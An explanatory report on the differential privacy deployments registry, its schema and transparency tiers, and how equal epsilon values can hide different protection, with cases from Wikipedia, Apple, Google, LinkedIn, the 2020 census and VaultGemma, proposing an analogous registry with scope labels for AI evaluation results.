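# A registry of AI deployment parameters modelled on the Epsilon Registry, and the scope labels it would need

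## What the Epsilon Registry is and what an AI version would hold

The Epsilon Registry is a public database of systems that use differential privacy, a mathematical technique for publishing statistics about a group while limiting what they can reveal about any one person. *Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019) proposed it. A working version, the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry, went online in September 2025 (announced in Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025, *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*). The registry's central field is epsilon (ε), a number that limits how much a system's output can reveal about any one person. Smaller values mean stronger protection. AI developers and evaluators also publish numbers about their systems, such as test scores and the success rates of attempted attacks, and a similar registry could collect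 them. It might also inherit the original's main weakness, that the same number can mean quite different things in two entries.

For example, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, publishes daily counts of page views by country and uses differential privacy to protect readers. Its release for July 2015 to early February 2017 and its release for the following six years both have ε = 1. But Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* that the guarantee covers 300 page views a day in the older release and only 30 in the later one. Somebody who opened 200 pages in a day therefore has the full stated protection in the older release and a good deal less in the later one. A list sorted by epsilon would put the two releases side by side, and most people would take them to be equally private.

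### Differential privacy and epsilon

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a computation. Imagine two datasets that match in every respect except that one includes a certain person's data and the other does not. Researchers call such datasets neighbours. Now run the same computation on both, with some randomness built in, typically a random number added to each count. The computation is differentially private if every possible output is almost as likely with the person's data as without it. In symbols, a computation A is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D₁ and D₂ and every output O,

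P[A(D₁) = O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D₂) = O]

Here P[A(D₁) = O] is the probability that A returns O when it runs on D₁, and e is about 2.718. Since the inequality also holds with D₁ and D₂ swapped, one person's data can make an output at most e^ε times more likely or e^ε times less likely.

*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, by Damien Desfontaines, illustrates ε with a survey about illegal drugs. Each participant flips a coin in secret. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they flip again, and say yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user then says yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, and e^1.1 is about 3, so ε is about 1.1. A yes doesn't prove that the person who gave it uses drugs, but the survey can still estimate how many participants do. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second coin. The other 150 came from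 the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 30% of participants use drugs.

The bound grows quickly with epsilon. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% suspicion that a certain person is in the dataset, or odds of 1 to 9. Seeing the output can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 5 they can reach about 16.5 to 1, which is how Ted gets from 10% to 94%. The other rows use the same arithmetic.

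| ε | e^ε | An output with a 0.2% chance can rise to at most | A 10% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.22% | 11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.54% | 23% |
| 5 | 148 | 30% | 94% |

These figures are upper limits, and a particular output may reveal much less. But an organisation that publishes ε = 5 has promised only the limit in the bottom row. Dwork and colleagues add that small epsilons are all alike, because e^ε is close to 1 + ε, whereas systems with the same large epsilon can behave very differently.

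### What an epsilon depends on

Many systems cannot keep every output under the e^ε limit. Bell-curve noise, for instance, has a small chance of producing an output that reveals far more. Delta (δ) is the allowance for such cases: for any set S of outputs, P[A(D₁) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D₂) in S] + δ. People often describe delta as the probability that something goes wrong, but Ted shows in *The privacy loss random variable* that this is only roughly right. The exact figure also weights each bad output by how far it exceeds the limit, which lowers delta from about 0.054 to 0.011 in Ted's example.

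The inequality also doesn't define "one person's data". The privacy unit defines it by specifying how two neighbouring datasets differ. According to *A glossary of differential privacy terms*, the difference can be a single record, all the records of one user, the value of one attribute, or anything in between. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a guide on the registry's own site, uses taxi trips to show why the choice matters. If the unit is a person, the published statistics hide whether someone took any taxis, whereas if the unit is a trip, they hide each trip but may reveal roughly how many that person took. If nobody takes more than ten trips, changing the unit from a person to a trip lets a publisher release the same statistics with a tenth of the noise at the same epsilon.

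Who adds the noise also matters. In the central model, an organisation collects the raw data and adds noise before publishing, so the people in the data have to trust it. In the local model, each person's phone or computer adds noise before sending any data, so people don't have to trust the organisation, but the totals are less accurate. The US Census Bureau used the central model for the 2020 census, while Apple uses the local model to learn which emoji are popular, according to Ted in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*.

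Composition describes how privacy loss adds up when the same data is used repeatedly. If two computations each satisfy ε-differential privacy and draw their noise independently, their probabilities multiply, and e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε), so publishing both results satisfies 2ε-differential privacy. An organisation can therefore set a total privacy budget and divide it among computations. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a budget of 2, which allows two computations at ε = 1, or one at 1 and two at ½.

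### Why Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan wanted a registry

In 2016 Dwork and colleagues interviewed 11 people at seven organisations, all those they then knew to be using differential privacy, and found no agreement on how to choose epsilon. One interviewee was considering values of 1, 2 and 4 over a year. Another gave a total budget of 0.1 and called it arbitrary. A public registry would let practitioners, who had so far worked more or less alone, learn what others had chosen and why. It would also put pressure on firms to do better by exposing what Dwork and colleagues call "privacy theatre", in which a firm uses the technique but sets it so weakly that it protects hardly anyone. They doubted that firms would disclose their settings by choice and argued for a law to make them. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) have since drafted a voluntary version for the US National Institute of Standards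 and Technology, in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*.

### What an AI registry would hold

An AI registry modelled on the Epsilon Registry would have one entry for each deployment, meaning a particular version of an AI model and the product, tools and safeguards around it. The entry would hold capability evaluation results, tested threat models and access conditions instead of privacy parameters.

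A capability evaluation measures what a system can do. Suppose an entry records that a model completed 65 of 100 programming tasks. If the model had one try at each task, it is a fairly strong programmer. But a model with a one-in-ten chance of success on any try would also complete about 65 tasks if it had ten independent tries at each, since 1 − 0.9^10 is about 0.65. The number of tries allowed, or attempt budget, therefore affects what the score means, much as the number of page views affects what the figure for the Wikipedia data means. The score can also depend on the harness, which is the software around the model during the test, including its prompts, tools and memory.

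A threat model describes who might attack or misuse a system, and with what access, skill, effort and aim. The registry would record the threat models that somebody had tested. For example, an entry might record that testers with no special training, an ordinary chat account and one working day tried to make the system help with 50 kinds of fraud and succeeded with three, an attack success rate of 6%. The same rate would be much more reassuring if a team of specialists had tried for a month.

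Access conditions cover both what the evaluators could reach when they tested the system and who may use the deployed system, and on what terms. For example, outside evaluators might have had two weeks with a model whose safeguards the developer had switched off, while the public can use that model only through a paid account with the safeguards on. An entry that said only "external access: yes" could describe either arrangement.

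Each value in these examples needs a scope label, a field that states the conditions under which the value holds. The clearest example in DP is the privacy unit, because changing it changes the guarantee even if epsilon stays the same. Many useful fields are not scope labels. The organisation's name, for instance, tells a reader whom to ask about an epsilon but does not affect the guarantee. A value without its scope label is hard to use. Ted's list includes an Apple system that identifies notable scenes in users' photos, for which Apple published ε = 1 and a delta but no privacy unit. The two Wikipedia releases have the same epsilon, but readers can't tell from that whether the Apple system's protection is closer to that of one release or the other, or far from both.

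DP researchers have not yet settled their own list of labels. *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study based on interviews with experts, works towards a standard privacy label for DP systems. It notes that Dwork and colleagues questioned their interviewees in detail about epsilon and the privacy unit but not about other important parameters, and it aims to identify every parameter that responsible disclosure needs.

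An AI registry would probably depend on its labels more heavily than the DP registry does. Epsilon comes from a proof that holds whatever an attacker knows now or learns later, whereas an attack success rate is an observation about particular testers and what they tried. DP theory also helps somewhat in converting results between conditions. Composition gives a total for repeated use, and Adeleye and colleagues can say that a heavy reader's privacy loss grows in proportion to the page views beyond the protected number. No comparable general formula converts a score under one harness into a score under another, or a novice's success rate into an expert's. Good labels would often show only that two AI results are not comparable.

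### Whether anyone has proposed it

A limited search of the web and of preprints found no published proposal to extend the Epsilon Registry to AI systems. Dwork and colleagues remark in their conclusion that the information needed to judge a DP system offers some insight into what people would need to evaluate algorithmic systems more generally, but they do not develop the idea. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) supports an Epsilon Registry and covers machine learning, but only in systems that use DP, so the values to be recorded are still epsilon and the privacy unit. In the other direction, model cards, the short documents in which AI developers describe a model, inspired Nanayakkara and colleagues' "deployment card", the registry's standard description of a DP system.

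The closest AI proposal is *AI Model Registries* (2024). Its fields include a model's size, the computing power used to train it, the security standards that protect it, and the mechanism and results of any evaluations the developer has run. Asking for the mechanism as well as the results is a step towards scope labels. But the entry describes a model, whereas a DP entry describes a system in use, and the evaluation field covers only the developer's own tests. A register of AI tests already exists. Since May 2026, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register* (2026), anyone adding a new test to the Inspect Evals collection has had to keep the code in a separate repository and register it with a short file. The register doesn't list the systems tested, but a deployment registry could use it to point to the exact test behind a score.

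The registry's designers therefore have to decide which values in an AI entry need a scope label and what each label should contain. They can draw on the DP registry's experience with epsilon and on how AI developers and evaluators already report their tests.

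## How the differential privacy registry describes a deployment

The registry's fields go back to the 2016 interviews. Three of the seven organisations interviewed were technology companies, and the others worked in government, telecommunications, energy and academic research. Dwork and colleagues held the interviews by telephone, and each took about two hours. They asked about epsilon, the privacy unit and the period over which any limit on privacy loss applied.

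The answers differed on every point. A researcher who worked on web browsing protected the domain names that people visited. Another interviewee protected each user as a whole, which was harder but closer to what people want. Some picked epsilon by running simulations until the results were useful enough, and others started from the value in an earlier system. One estimated how likely an attacker was to identify somebody and worked back to an epsilon that would prevent it. According to Dwork and colleagues, this was the only approach that put privacy ahead of useful results.

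The epsilons are harder to compare. One organisation's total budget of 0.1 looks ten to forty times stricter than another's values of 1, 2 and 4 over a year, but the published quotation about the 0.1 gives no period. If that budget reset every month, it would allow a privacy loss of up to 1.2 over a year, which is within the other organisation's range. The paper doesn't give a privacy unit for either figure. The interviews show that practice varied, but it is hard to say by how much.

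### The seven items of 2019

Dwork and colleagues wanted organisations to disclose seven things about each dataset:

1. Paths of privacy loss, meaning the uses of the data through which one person's information can reach or affect somebody else. In targeted advertising, the audience counts that advertisers see are one path and the billing system is another.
2. Granularity, which the present registry calls the privacy unit. A film recommendation service might protect each film that somebody watches or their whole viewing history.
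3. Epsilon per datum, meaning the epsilon for each protected item on each path.
4. Burn rate, the cumulative privacy loss per user per unit of time.
5. The retirement threshold, meaning the total loss, if any, at which the organisation stops using the data.
6. The variant of differential privacy, such as the pure version or the approximate version, which adds a delta.
7. The justification for all these choices, including whether anybody checked them.

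Under this plan, an entry could hold several epsilons. An advertising firm might have one for its audience counts and another for its bills, and a reader would need both values to judge the system.

Granularity matters more when each person uses the system many times. Most people visit a flu self-assessment website only a handful of times, so protecting each visit is close to protecting the whole person. A guarantee for each film protects a viewer much less, because it doesn't hide a taste that shows across hundreds of films.

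The burn rate and the retirement threshold deal with another problem, which is that a firm can publish a small epsilon, use up its budget and then start a new budget for the same people. Dwork and colleagues mention resetting budgets and setting high epsilons as ways for a firm to advertise differential privacy while providing little or none.

### From a blog post to a working registry

In 2021 Desfontaines started a list of real-world uses of differential privacy, which he still updates. It became a standard reference, but Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) point out in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* that it mostly gives short summaries and privacy parameters, and that it depends on one person. In spring 2024 a team at Oblivious, an Irish privacy company, built a first prototype of the registry as a blog post with a table, which had columns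 for the parameters, the privacy unit and the deployment model.

OpenDP, an open-source project based at Harvard, then developed the prototype with Oblivious. Nanayakkara and colleagues wrote a fuller schema (the list of fields and their definitions) and used public documents to fill it in for 21 deployments. The registry that went online in September 2025 incorporates much of their work. That month, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft report, IR 8588, in which Altman and colleagues propose that NIST host the registry.

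NIST has apparently not yet taken over the registry, and OpenDP hosts the version that people can use. NIST (2026) said in a post for Data Privacy Week that it looked forward to finalising the registry during the year. A slide deck from February, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026), scheduled a revised paper for around April, a public plan for around June and a launch for around August. In March, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*, the group was still revising the paper and answering comments. A news item from Harvard's engineering school, *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*, describes NIST's final decision as pending. In August the publication page of Salil Vadhan, who leads the Harvard team, still listed only the September 2025 draft of the report by Altman and colleagues. A web search in early December 2026 found no announcement that NIST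 had launched the registry or dropped the plan.

*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) reports that on 4 June the Secretary of Commerce issued an order on how the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis must protect confidential data. The order bans noise in their statistics, which rules out differential privacy as statisticians normally achieve it. The ban applies only to these two bureaus, but *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (Desfontaines) reproduces the order's text, which also calls any use of noise inconsistent with the policies of the Department of Commerce, to which NIST belongs. It is not known whether this has affected NIST's plan to host the registry.

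### The fields of an entry

The schema in the NIST draft has 32 fields. Ten hold basic information, such as the data product's name, publisher, purpose, region and sector, and links to documents. Three administrative fields record the entry's approval status, authors and tier. The other 19 describe the differential privacy, and the table below sorts them by subject. Altman and colleagues assign each field to one of three tiers, according to how detailed a description must be to include it.

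| Subject | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Name of the variant | Which datasets the guarantee applies to; any quantities published without protection |
| Privacy unit | General unit, such as a user or a household | Exact definition of neighbouring datasets |
| Parameters | Values of epsilon, delta and so on | (A field for details exists but has no tier) |
| Deployment model | Central, local or another model | Who can see the data and whom people have to trust |
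| Releases | One or many | Future plans, or when the budget resets and whether the data ever retire |
| Data source | Static or dynamic | |
| Access | Interactive or not | How analysts share the budget and whether they might pool results |
| Implementation | | Preprocessing, mechanisms, composition, post-processing and justification |

A feature of Apple's Safari browser is an example of what goes into these fields. Some websites automatically play videos with sound, and Apple wants to know on which sites people tend to mute them and on which they keep watching. These details come from Desfontaines's list, not from a registry entry.

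The basic fields give the deployment's name as Safari Autoplay Intent Detection, its curator as Apple, its sector as technology and its type of curator as industry. The intended use is to learn how people react to autoplaying videos on different sites.

The next fields give the guarantee. Desfontaines lists ε = 16 and no delta, which suggests that the variant is pure differential privacy. In Apple's documents, the privacy unit is a single data collection event. Each device sends only a limited number of events a day, so Desfontaines converted the guarantee to cover everything a user sends in a day, a unit called the user-day. If the limit were two events a day, ε = 8 per event and ε = 16 per user-day would describe the same system. An entry could correctly give either number, as long as it also gave the matching unit.

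The deployment model is local, because each device adds noise before it sends anything. The data source is dynamic, because new events keep arriving, so the release type is "many releases". Nanayakkara and colleagues always pair the two, because new data lead to new results. Access is interactive if Apple's analysts can ask new questions after seeing earlier answers, and non-interactive if Apple fixed all the questions in advance.

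A Tier 3 entry would also have to define which datasets count as neighbours, for example two collections of reports that differ only in what one device sent on one day. It would name the mechanism that adds the noise and explain how privacy losses add up across questions. It would also describe the trust assumptions, which matter here because Apple removes identifying details from the reports and shuffles them, making it harder to tell which device sent which report. Desfontaines expects that taking this into account would give a tighter guarantee in the central model. Somebody who trusts Apple to shuffle the reports properly could then rely on an epsilon smaller than 16, but anyone else would still have to use 16.

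### The three transparency tiers

The tiers also serve as grades for whole entries. According to OpenDP's *Transparency Tiers*, a Tier 1 entry has the basic information, a Tier 2 entry adds the variant, the privacy unit, the parameters and the deployment model, and a Tier 3 entry adds the detailed descriptions and the reasons for the choices. The grade reflects how much an entry discloses, not how well the system protects people. A company that fully documents a very weak guarantee can therefore get a higher tier than one that describes a strong guarantee in a two-paragraph blog post.

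The registry has tiers mainly because requiring every field would have excluded many deployments. The first entries came from articles, white papers and company blogs, some of which contain far more detail than others. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe the tiers as a compromise between making registration easy and making deployments transparent.

OpenDP's instructions for contributors, *deployments-registry-data*, require only the Tier 1 fields. Epsilon is a Tier 2 field, so the registry accepts entries without an epsilon value, even though it began as the Epsilon Registry. The schema also calls the privacy unit a Tier 2 requirement, which means that an entry needs a unit only to earn the Tier 2 grade.

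Altman and colleagues reported over 30 entries in the registry on 15 December 2025, the latest published count. No published count gives a breakdown by tier. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey that found at least 42 deployments in papers and blog posts, so the registry probably still lacked some known deployments. The entries include systems from Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's national statistics office.

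### What a Tier 2 entry leaves open

A registry entry might list pure differential privacy, privacy unit "user", ε = 1, central model, many releases, dynamic data and interactive access. This entry leaves out at least six things that could change a comparison with other systems, even though every Tier 2 field has a value and the epsilon has a unit beside it.

The reader doesn't know whether a user is a person, an account or a device. If it is an account, somebody with two accounts could have a privacy loss of up to 2. The Safari figure may have the same problem, since the daily limit appears to apply to each device, and somebody with a phone and a laptop could then send twice as many events. The two Wikipedia releases could also look identical at this tier. Their guarantees cover 300 and 30 page views a day, but a contributor who entered "page views in a day" as the general unit for both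 would have to put the numbers in the Tier 3 description.

The period is missing too. An epsilon of 1 might cover each daily release, each month's releases or everything the organisation will ever publish from the data. If the budget resets every day, the bound on the total loss after a year is 365. "Many releases" indicates that the period matters but doesn't specify it. The reset period belongs in the field for release details, along with how the organisation manages privacy loss over time and whether it ever retires the data. That field now contains most of the 2019 paper's fourth and fifth items.

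When access is interactive, the organisation might give all its analysts a joint budget of 1, or it might give each analyst a budget of 1. In the second case, ten analysts could cause a privacy loss of up to 10 if they compared their results. The Tier 3 access field covers both how the organisation divides the budget and whether it assumes that analysts don't pool what they learn.

The word "central" means that the organisation holds the raw data, but it doesn't specify who else can see them. Staff, contractors and partner organisations might all have access. Epsilon limits only what the published output reveals, not what people with direct access to the data can see, so the reader needs the trust assumptions to know whom the guarantee protects against.

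Some published numbers may have no protection. An organisation might add noise to its counts for each town but publish the exact national total, in which case the epsilon covers only the town counts. Information about the national total would appear at Tier 3, under unprotected quantities.

Finally, privacy loss can happen before the organisation publishes anything. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a researcher who publishes one statistic if the Speaker of the House is in the dataset and a different one if not. Even if both statistics have plenty of noise, the choice between them reveals whether the Speaker is there. Real cases are usually less blatant, but analysts often explore data before deciding what to publish. The preprocessing field, also at Tier 3, records whether they counted the privacy loss from this exploration.

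A Tier 3 entry should cover all six points, but finding them may take some reading. Altman and colleagues use structured fields for values that people can compare directly and free text for many of the details. Nanayakkara and colleagues designed their prototype to let users sort and filter its columns, including the one with the privacy unit and parameters. If the reset period appears only in a paragraph about releases, users can't easily filter for systems whose budget covers a full year. An AI registry would do better to give such a condition its own field next to the value, even if a longer explanation goes elsewhere.

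Under the 2019 proposal, organisations would disclose all seven items. In the present schema, an entry needs only a general privacy unit, an epsilon and a variant to reach Tier 2. The burn rate, the retirement threshold and the justification are not needed until Tier 3. The paths of privacy loss no longer have their own field, and the nearest equivalent is the Tier 3 description of who can see the data. The original items on time and exposure are therefore mostly optional, even though Dwork and colleagues thought a budget that resets could make a guarantee nearly worthless.

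### A field without a tier

The field for parameter details has no tier. Altman and colleagues define it as a place for additional details or interpretations "if necessary", but some numbers are misleading without it. Two other Apple features on Desfontaines's list share a single budget of 8. If each had its own entry with ε = 8, a reader who added them up would get 16, twice the real bound. A note in the details field or the Tier 3 composition field could prevent this. The details field could also explain how the Safari figure was converted from events to user-days. Otherwise, a reader who compared the 16 for Safari with the number in Apple's documents would think that one of them was wrong.

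Leaving the field empty doesn't lower an entry's grade, because the field has no tier. Contributors have to notice that a number needs explaining, which is hardest when they already know what it means.

There may be a related gap at Tier 1. The Apple system that identifies notable scenes in photos has a published epsilon and delta but no privacy unit, so it shouldn't qualify for Tier 2. But OpenDP asks contributors to fill in as many fields as they can, so a Tier 1 entry could show ε = 1 with no unit unless the automatic checks or a reviewer stopped it. That entry would contain more information than the tier requires, but it would be easier to misread than one with no epsilon. Requiring anyone who enters an epsilon to also enter its unit, whatever the tier, would solve this.

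## How equal values of epsilon can mean different protection

Even when two registry entries both state a privacy unit, a reader usually has to convert one epsilon before comparing the two. The simplest conversion is group privacy. If two datasets differ in k units, changing one unit at a time turns the first into the second in k steps. Each step makes any output at most e^ε times more likely, so all k steps make it at most e^(kε) times more likely. A system that protects one unit with ε therefore protects any k units with kε.

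### Page views on Wikipedia

The two Wikipedia releases both have ε = 1, but the older one protects 300 page views a day and the later one only 30. The older release therefore fully covers somebody who opened 200 pages in a day. In the later one, those views fill six units of 30 and part of a seventh, so group privacy gives an epsilon of 7 for that person's day. The proportional rule that Adeleye and colleagues use gives about 6.7. Under either rule, an observer who starts with a 10% suspicion about that day's browsing could reach at most 23% from the older release and about 99% from the later one.

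The older release therefore gives better protection to people who only read, but heavy editors may get about the same from both, because the two periods counted page views differently. Until February 2017, Wikimedia's logs added a page view every time an editor refreshed the preview of an edit. An editor who opened 20 pages and refreshed previews 280 times produced 300 page views under the old rule and would have produced 20 under the new one. Both releases would cover all of that activity at ε = 1. Adeleye and colleagues chose the larger unit for the older data for this reason.

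Group privacy can be used to derive an epsilon for a larger unit from that of a smaller one, but not the reverse. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Desfontaines gives a fictional example of a model trained on hospital records, with ε = 21 for each patient, 7 for each visit and 2 for each diagnosis. An outsider who knew only the 21 could conclude only that the epsilon for a diagnosis is at most 21, since a diagnosis is part of a patient's record. Finding the smaller values requires a new analysis by somebody who knows the algorithm. They are useful because 75% of the patients in the example made a single visit, so their own limit is 7.

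### Days, months and repeated queries

A unit can also include a period of time. Desfontaines compares two imaginary processes, A with ε = 0.2 per user-day and B with ε = 3 per user-month. For a single day's data, A limits the privacy loss to 0.2, while B limits it only to 3. Over a 30-day month, A's losses can add up to 30 × 0.2 = 6, while B's limit is still 3. A is better for someone who worries about one visit to a clinic, and B for someone who worries about a pattern that shows over weeks. The better choice also depends on how often a person uses the service, because anyone active on fewer than 15 days a month has a monthly limit below 3 under A.

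Real systems change rank in the same way. Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues (2020), in *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API*, converted the values that several companies had published into daily and monthly totals. Four of their examples are below.

| System | Model | Published ε | Daily ε | Monthly ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google RAPPOR, browser home pages | Local | 0.534 per half-hourly report | 25.63 | 769 |
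| Apple, popular emoji | Local | 4 per day | 4 | 120 |
| Google, Community Mobility Reports | Central | 0.11 or 0.22 per statistic | 2.64 | 79.2 |
| LinkedIn, Audience Engagements API | Central | 0.15 per step of a query | Not given | 34.9 |

RAPPOR, which Google has since retired, has a much smaller published epsilon than Apple's emoji system, but its monthly total of 769 is more than six times as large. That total applies only to somebody who generates a new record every half hour. RAPPOR stores its noisy answer and reuses it when the record hasn't changed, so someone who keeps the same home page loses far less privacy. Multiplying epsilon by the number of reports gives a correct upper limit on the loss, but hardly anyone would come near it.

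The LinkedIn system lets marketers ask, for example, which articles are most popular with people in a certain job. Desfontaines's list gives ε = 0.15 for each query, but in the paper by Rogers and colleagues this is the parameter for one noisy step inside a query. The default method for finding the top k items has an epsilon of (2k + 1) × 0.15. A query for the top ten articles can therefore have an epsilon of 3.15, which is 21 times the value Desfontaines gives.

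Each analyst has a monthly allowance of about 3,000 steps. Adding 0.15 three thousand times gives 450. Rogers and colleagues get a total of 34.9 by using a composition theorem that accounts for how unlikely it is for thousands of independent losses all to be near their maximum. In exchange, they accept a small delta of 7 × 10⁻⁹.

The epsilon of 34.9 covers one user's data, for one month, against one analyst. If two analysts pooled their answers, the combined epsilon could reach 69.8, but Rogers and colleagues assume that analysts don't do this. LinkedIn limits the gain from pooling by giving everybody the same noisy answer to the same query on the same day, so colluding analysts can't average the noise away by repeating each other's queries. They could still combine answers to different queries.

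### A keyboard with two epsilons

Google's Gboard keyboard learns new words, such as "dragonborn" and "yayyy", from what people type. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Gboard finds these words one letter at a time. If many people have typed words that begin with COV, the server queries a new group of phones for the next letter. A phone whose owner typed COVID-19 would report only COVI, and would randomise that before sending it.

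The randomisation has a local ε of 10, so the server could find one report up to 22,000 times more likely if the owner typed one word than if the owner typed another. The published word list has a central ε of 0.315, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Both values protect a single word in the same system. The second is smaller because somebody who sees only the combined results has to pick out one randomised report from about 30 million. Sun and colleagues give a formula for this effect, which researchers call amplification:

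ε′ ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε − 1) × (4√(2 ln(4/δ)) / √((e^ε + 1)n) + 4/n))

Here ε is the local value, ε′ is the central value and n is the number of reports. Putting in the Gboard numbers gives about 0.57. Sun and colleagues obtained 0.315 from a more precise numerical calculation. The formula also requires n to be large enough. With a tenth as many reports, it would not apply to a local epsilon of 10, so a keyboard for a less common language couldn't quote the same pair of values.

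Each person can contribute up to 60 words over 60 days, and group privacy extends both guarantees to all of that person's contributions. When a system has a delta, the delta for k units is δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which grows quickly as k increases.

| What the guarantee covers | Against the server | Against somebody who sees only the results |
|---|---|---|
| One word | ε = 10 | ε = 0.315, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
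| All 60 words from one person | ε = 600 | ε = 18.9, δ ≈ 0.04 |

A delta of 0.04 is far too large to be reassuring. An analysis of this particular algorithm might well find a tighter limit for a whole person, and Sun and colleagues mention a user-level guarantee as future work. Until somebody does that analysis, the epsilon of 0.315 guarantees strong protection for a word but very little for a person.

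### Neighbours and variants in the 2020 US census

The U.S. Census Bureau (2021) announced a total ε of 19.61 for the data that states use to redraw voting districts, with 17.14 for the file on persons and 2.47 for the file on housing units. But the bureau tracked privacy loss using a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. Unlike pure differential privacy, this variant sets no fixed limit on the loss, but large losses must be about as rare as they would be with bell-curve noise. Its parameter ρ (rho) controls their size. Desfontaines lists ρ = 2.63 for the redistricting data.

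A common formula for the conversion is ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), so the result depends on which delta the reader picks. For ρ = 2.63, the formula gives an epsilon of 13.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 18.2 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, although the noise in the data is the same. Values of ρ add up across computations, and because of the square root, adding them first and converting once gives a lower total epsilon than converting each file's ρ separately and adding the epsilons.

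The newest Wikipedia release, which covers data from February 2023 onwards, has ρ = 0.015. Adeleye and colleagues describe this as a stronger guarantee than ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁷. The common formula for converting ρ to ε gives 0.85 at δ = 10⁻⁵, while Desfontaines uses a tighter conversion and lists 0.72. When he adopted that conversion, several epsilons on his list fell although the systems had not changed. The 0.72 is therefore a converted value, whereas the ε = 1 of the older releases is not. The releases also differ in what they protect, which is a device's visits in a day for the newest and a fixed number of page views for the older ones.

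The census figures also use a different definition of neighbouring datasets from many other epsilon figures. Under the add-or-remove definition, one dataset has an extra person. Under the replace-one definition, both have the same number of people, but one person's data differ. Replacing someone means removing one person and adding another, so an add-or-remove guarantee of ε implies a replace-one guarantee of at most 2ε.

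In a table of residents by town, removing a person (add-or-remove) changes one count by 1, while moving a person to another town (replace-one) changes two counts by 1 each. With the same bell-curve noise, ρ is therefore twice as large under replace-one. If the redistricting data were a single table of this kind, their ρ of 2.63 would be about 1.3 under add-or-remove, and the epsilon at δ = 10⁻⁵ would fall from 13.6 to 9.1. The real data are more complicated, but Desfontaines confirms that replace-one makes the census budgets look larger than they would under add-or-remove.

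No general formula converts a replace-one guarantee back into an add-or-remove guarantee. A publisher can release the exact number of people in a dataset without affecting a replace-one guarantee, because replacing somebody leaves the number unchanged. The same release would break any add-or-remove guarantee. The Census Bureau publishes certain totals exactly and leaves them out of its privacy accounting.

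### A mobility dataset without a stated unit

In *Hierarchical organization of urban mobility and its connection with city livability* (2019), Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues used weekly counts of trips by 300 million Google users, with ε = 0.66 and a negligible delta. They called the guarantee "very strong" and wrote that an attacker trying to learn whether a user was in the data could improve on a random guess by at most about 16 percentage points. The arithmetic is right for a single protected unit, since e^0.66/(1 + e^0.66) is about 66%. But they didn't say what the unit was, and "a user" suggested that it was a person.

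Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022), in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, noted that the guarantee covers only a single trip. They tested the attack on other mobility data with the same noise. For people who made three different trips in a week, the attacker was right 70.5% of the time, above the supposed maximum of 66%. One of the researchers made 32 different trips in a typical week, which would let an attacker identify his presence with 95.4% certainty. Allowing for up to 70 trips a week, they calculated a cautious limit of ε = 46.2 for a person's week and 2,402.4 for the year of data.

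In *Reply to: On the difficulty of achieving differential privacy in practice*, Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) clarified that the unit was whether somebody had travelled from one particular area to another in a particular week, and agreed that they "should have been more specific". They also argued that the criticism overstated the risk, because some of the 32 trips would probably merge in areas of about 1.3 square kilometres, and because an attacker who knows everybody else's data is unrealistic.

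Both objections are reasonable, but they don't justify the original sentence about a user. The exchange also gives some idea of how loose the group privacy bound can be. For three trips, it allows an attacker up to 88% certainty, while Houssiau and colleagues measured 70.5%. The 88% is a worst-case limit and the 70.5% is the average success of one attack, so an attacker's actual certainty about a particular person may be anywhere below 88%.

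### A language model that protects sequences

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it trained from the start with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which the team made by packing short documents together and splitting long ones. One unit can therefore contain several people's data, and one person's data can be in many units.

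The training mixture also includes some documents up to seven times, and each copy of a sequence counts as a separate unit. If a web page with somebody's phone number fits into one sequence and occurs seven times, group privacy gives ε = 14 and δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the page. A single document of 13,000 tokens is long enough to fill 13 sequences, and with 13 or more the formula gives a δ above 1, which provides no guarantee.

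Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in a blog post that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. They add that protecting each user would be better where developers can tell which data belong to whom. That is hard to do with text from the open web.

Tests of memorisation fit this account. The VaultGemma Team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, drawn evenly across the data sources, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorised text. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead used about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model without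 differential privacy. The Pile isn't VaultGemma's own training set, so nobody outside Google can check how often the model saw each passage. But a guarantee for each sequence should be weakest for frequent text, so the result doesn't contradict the ε of 2.

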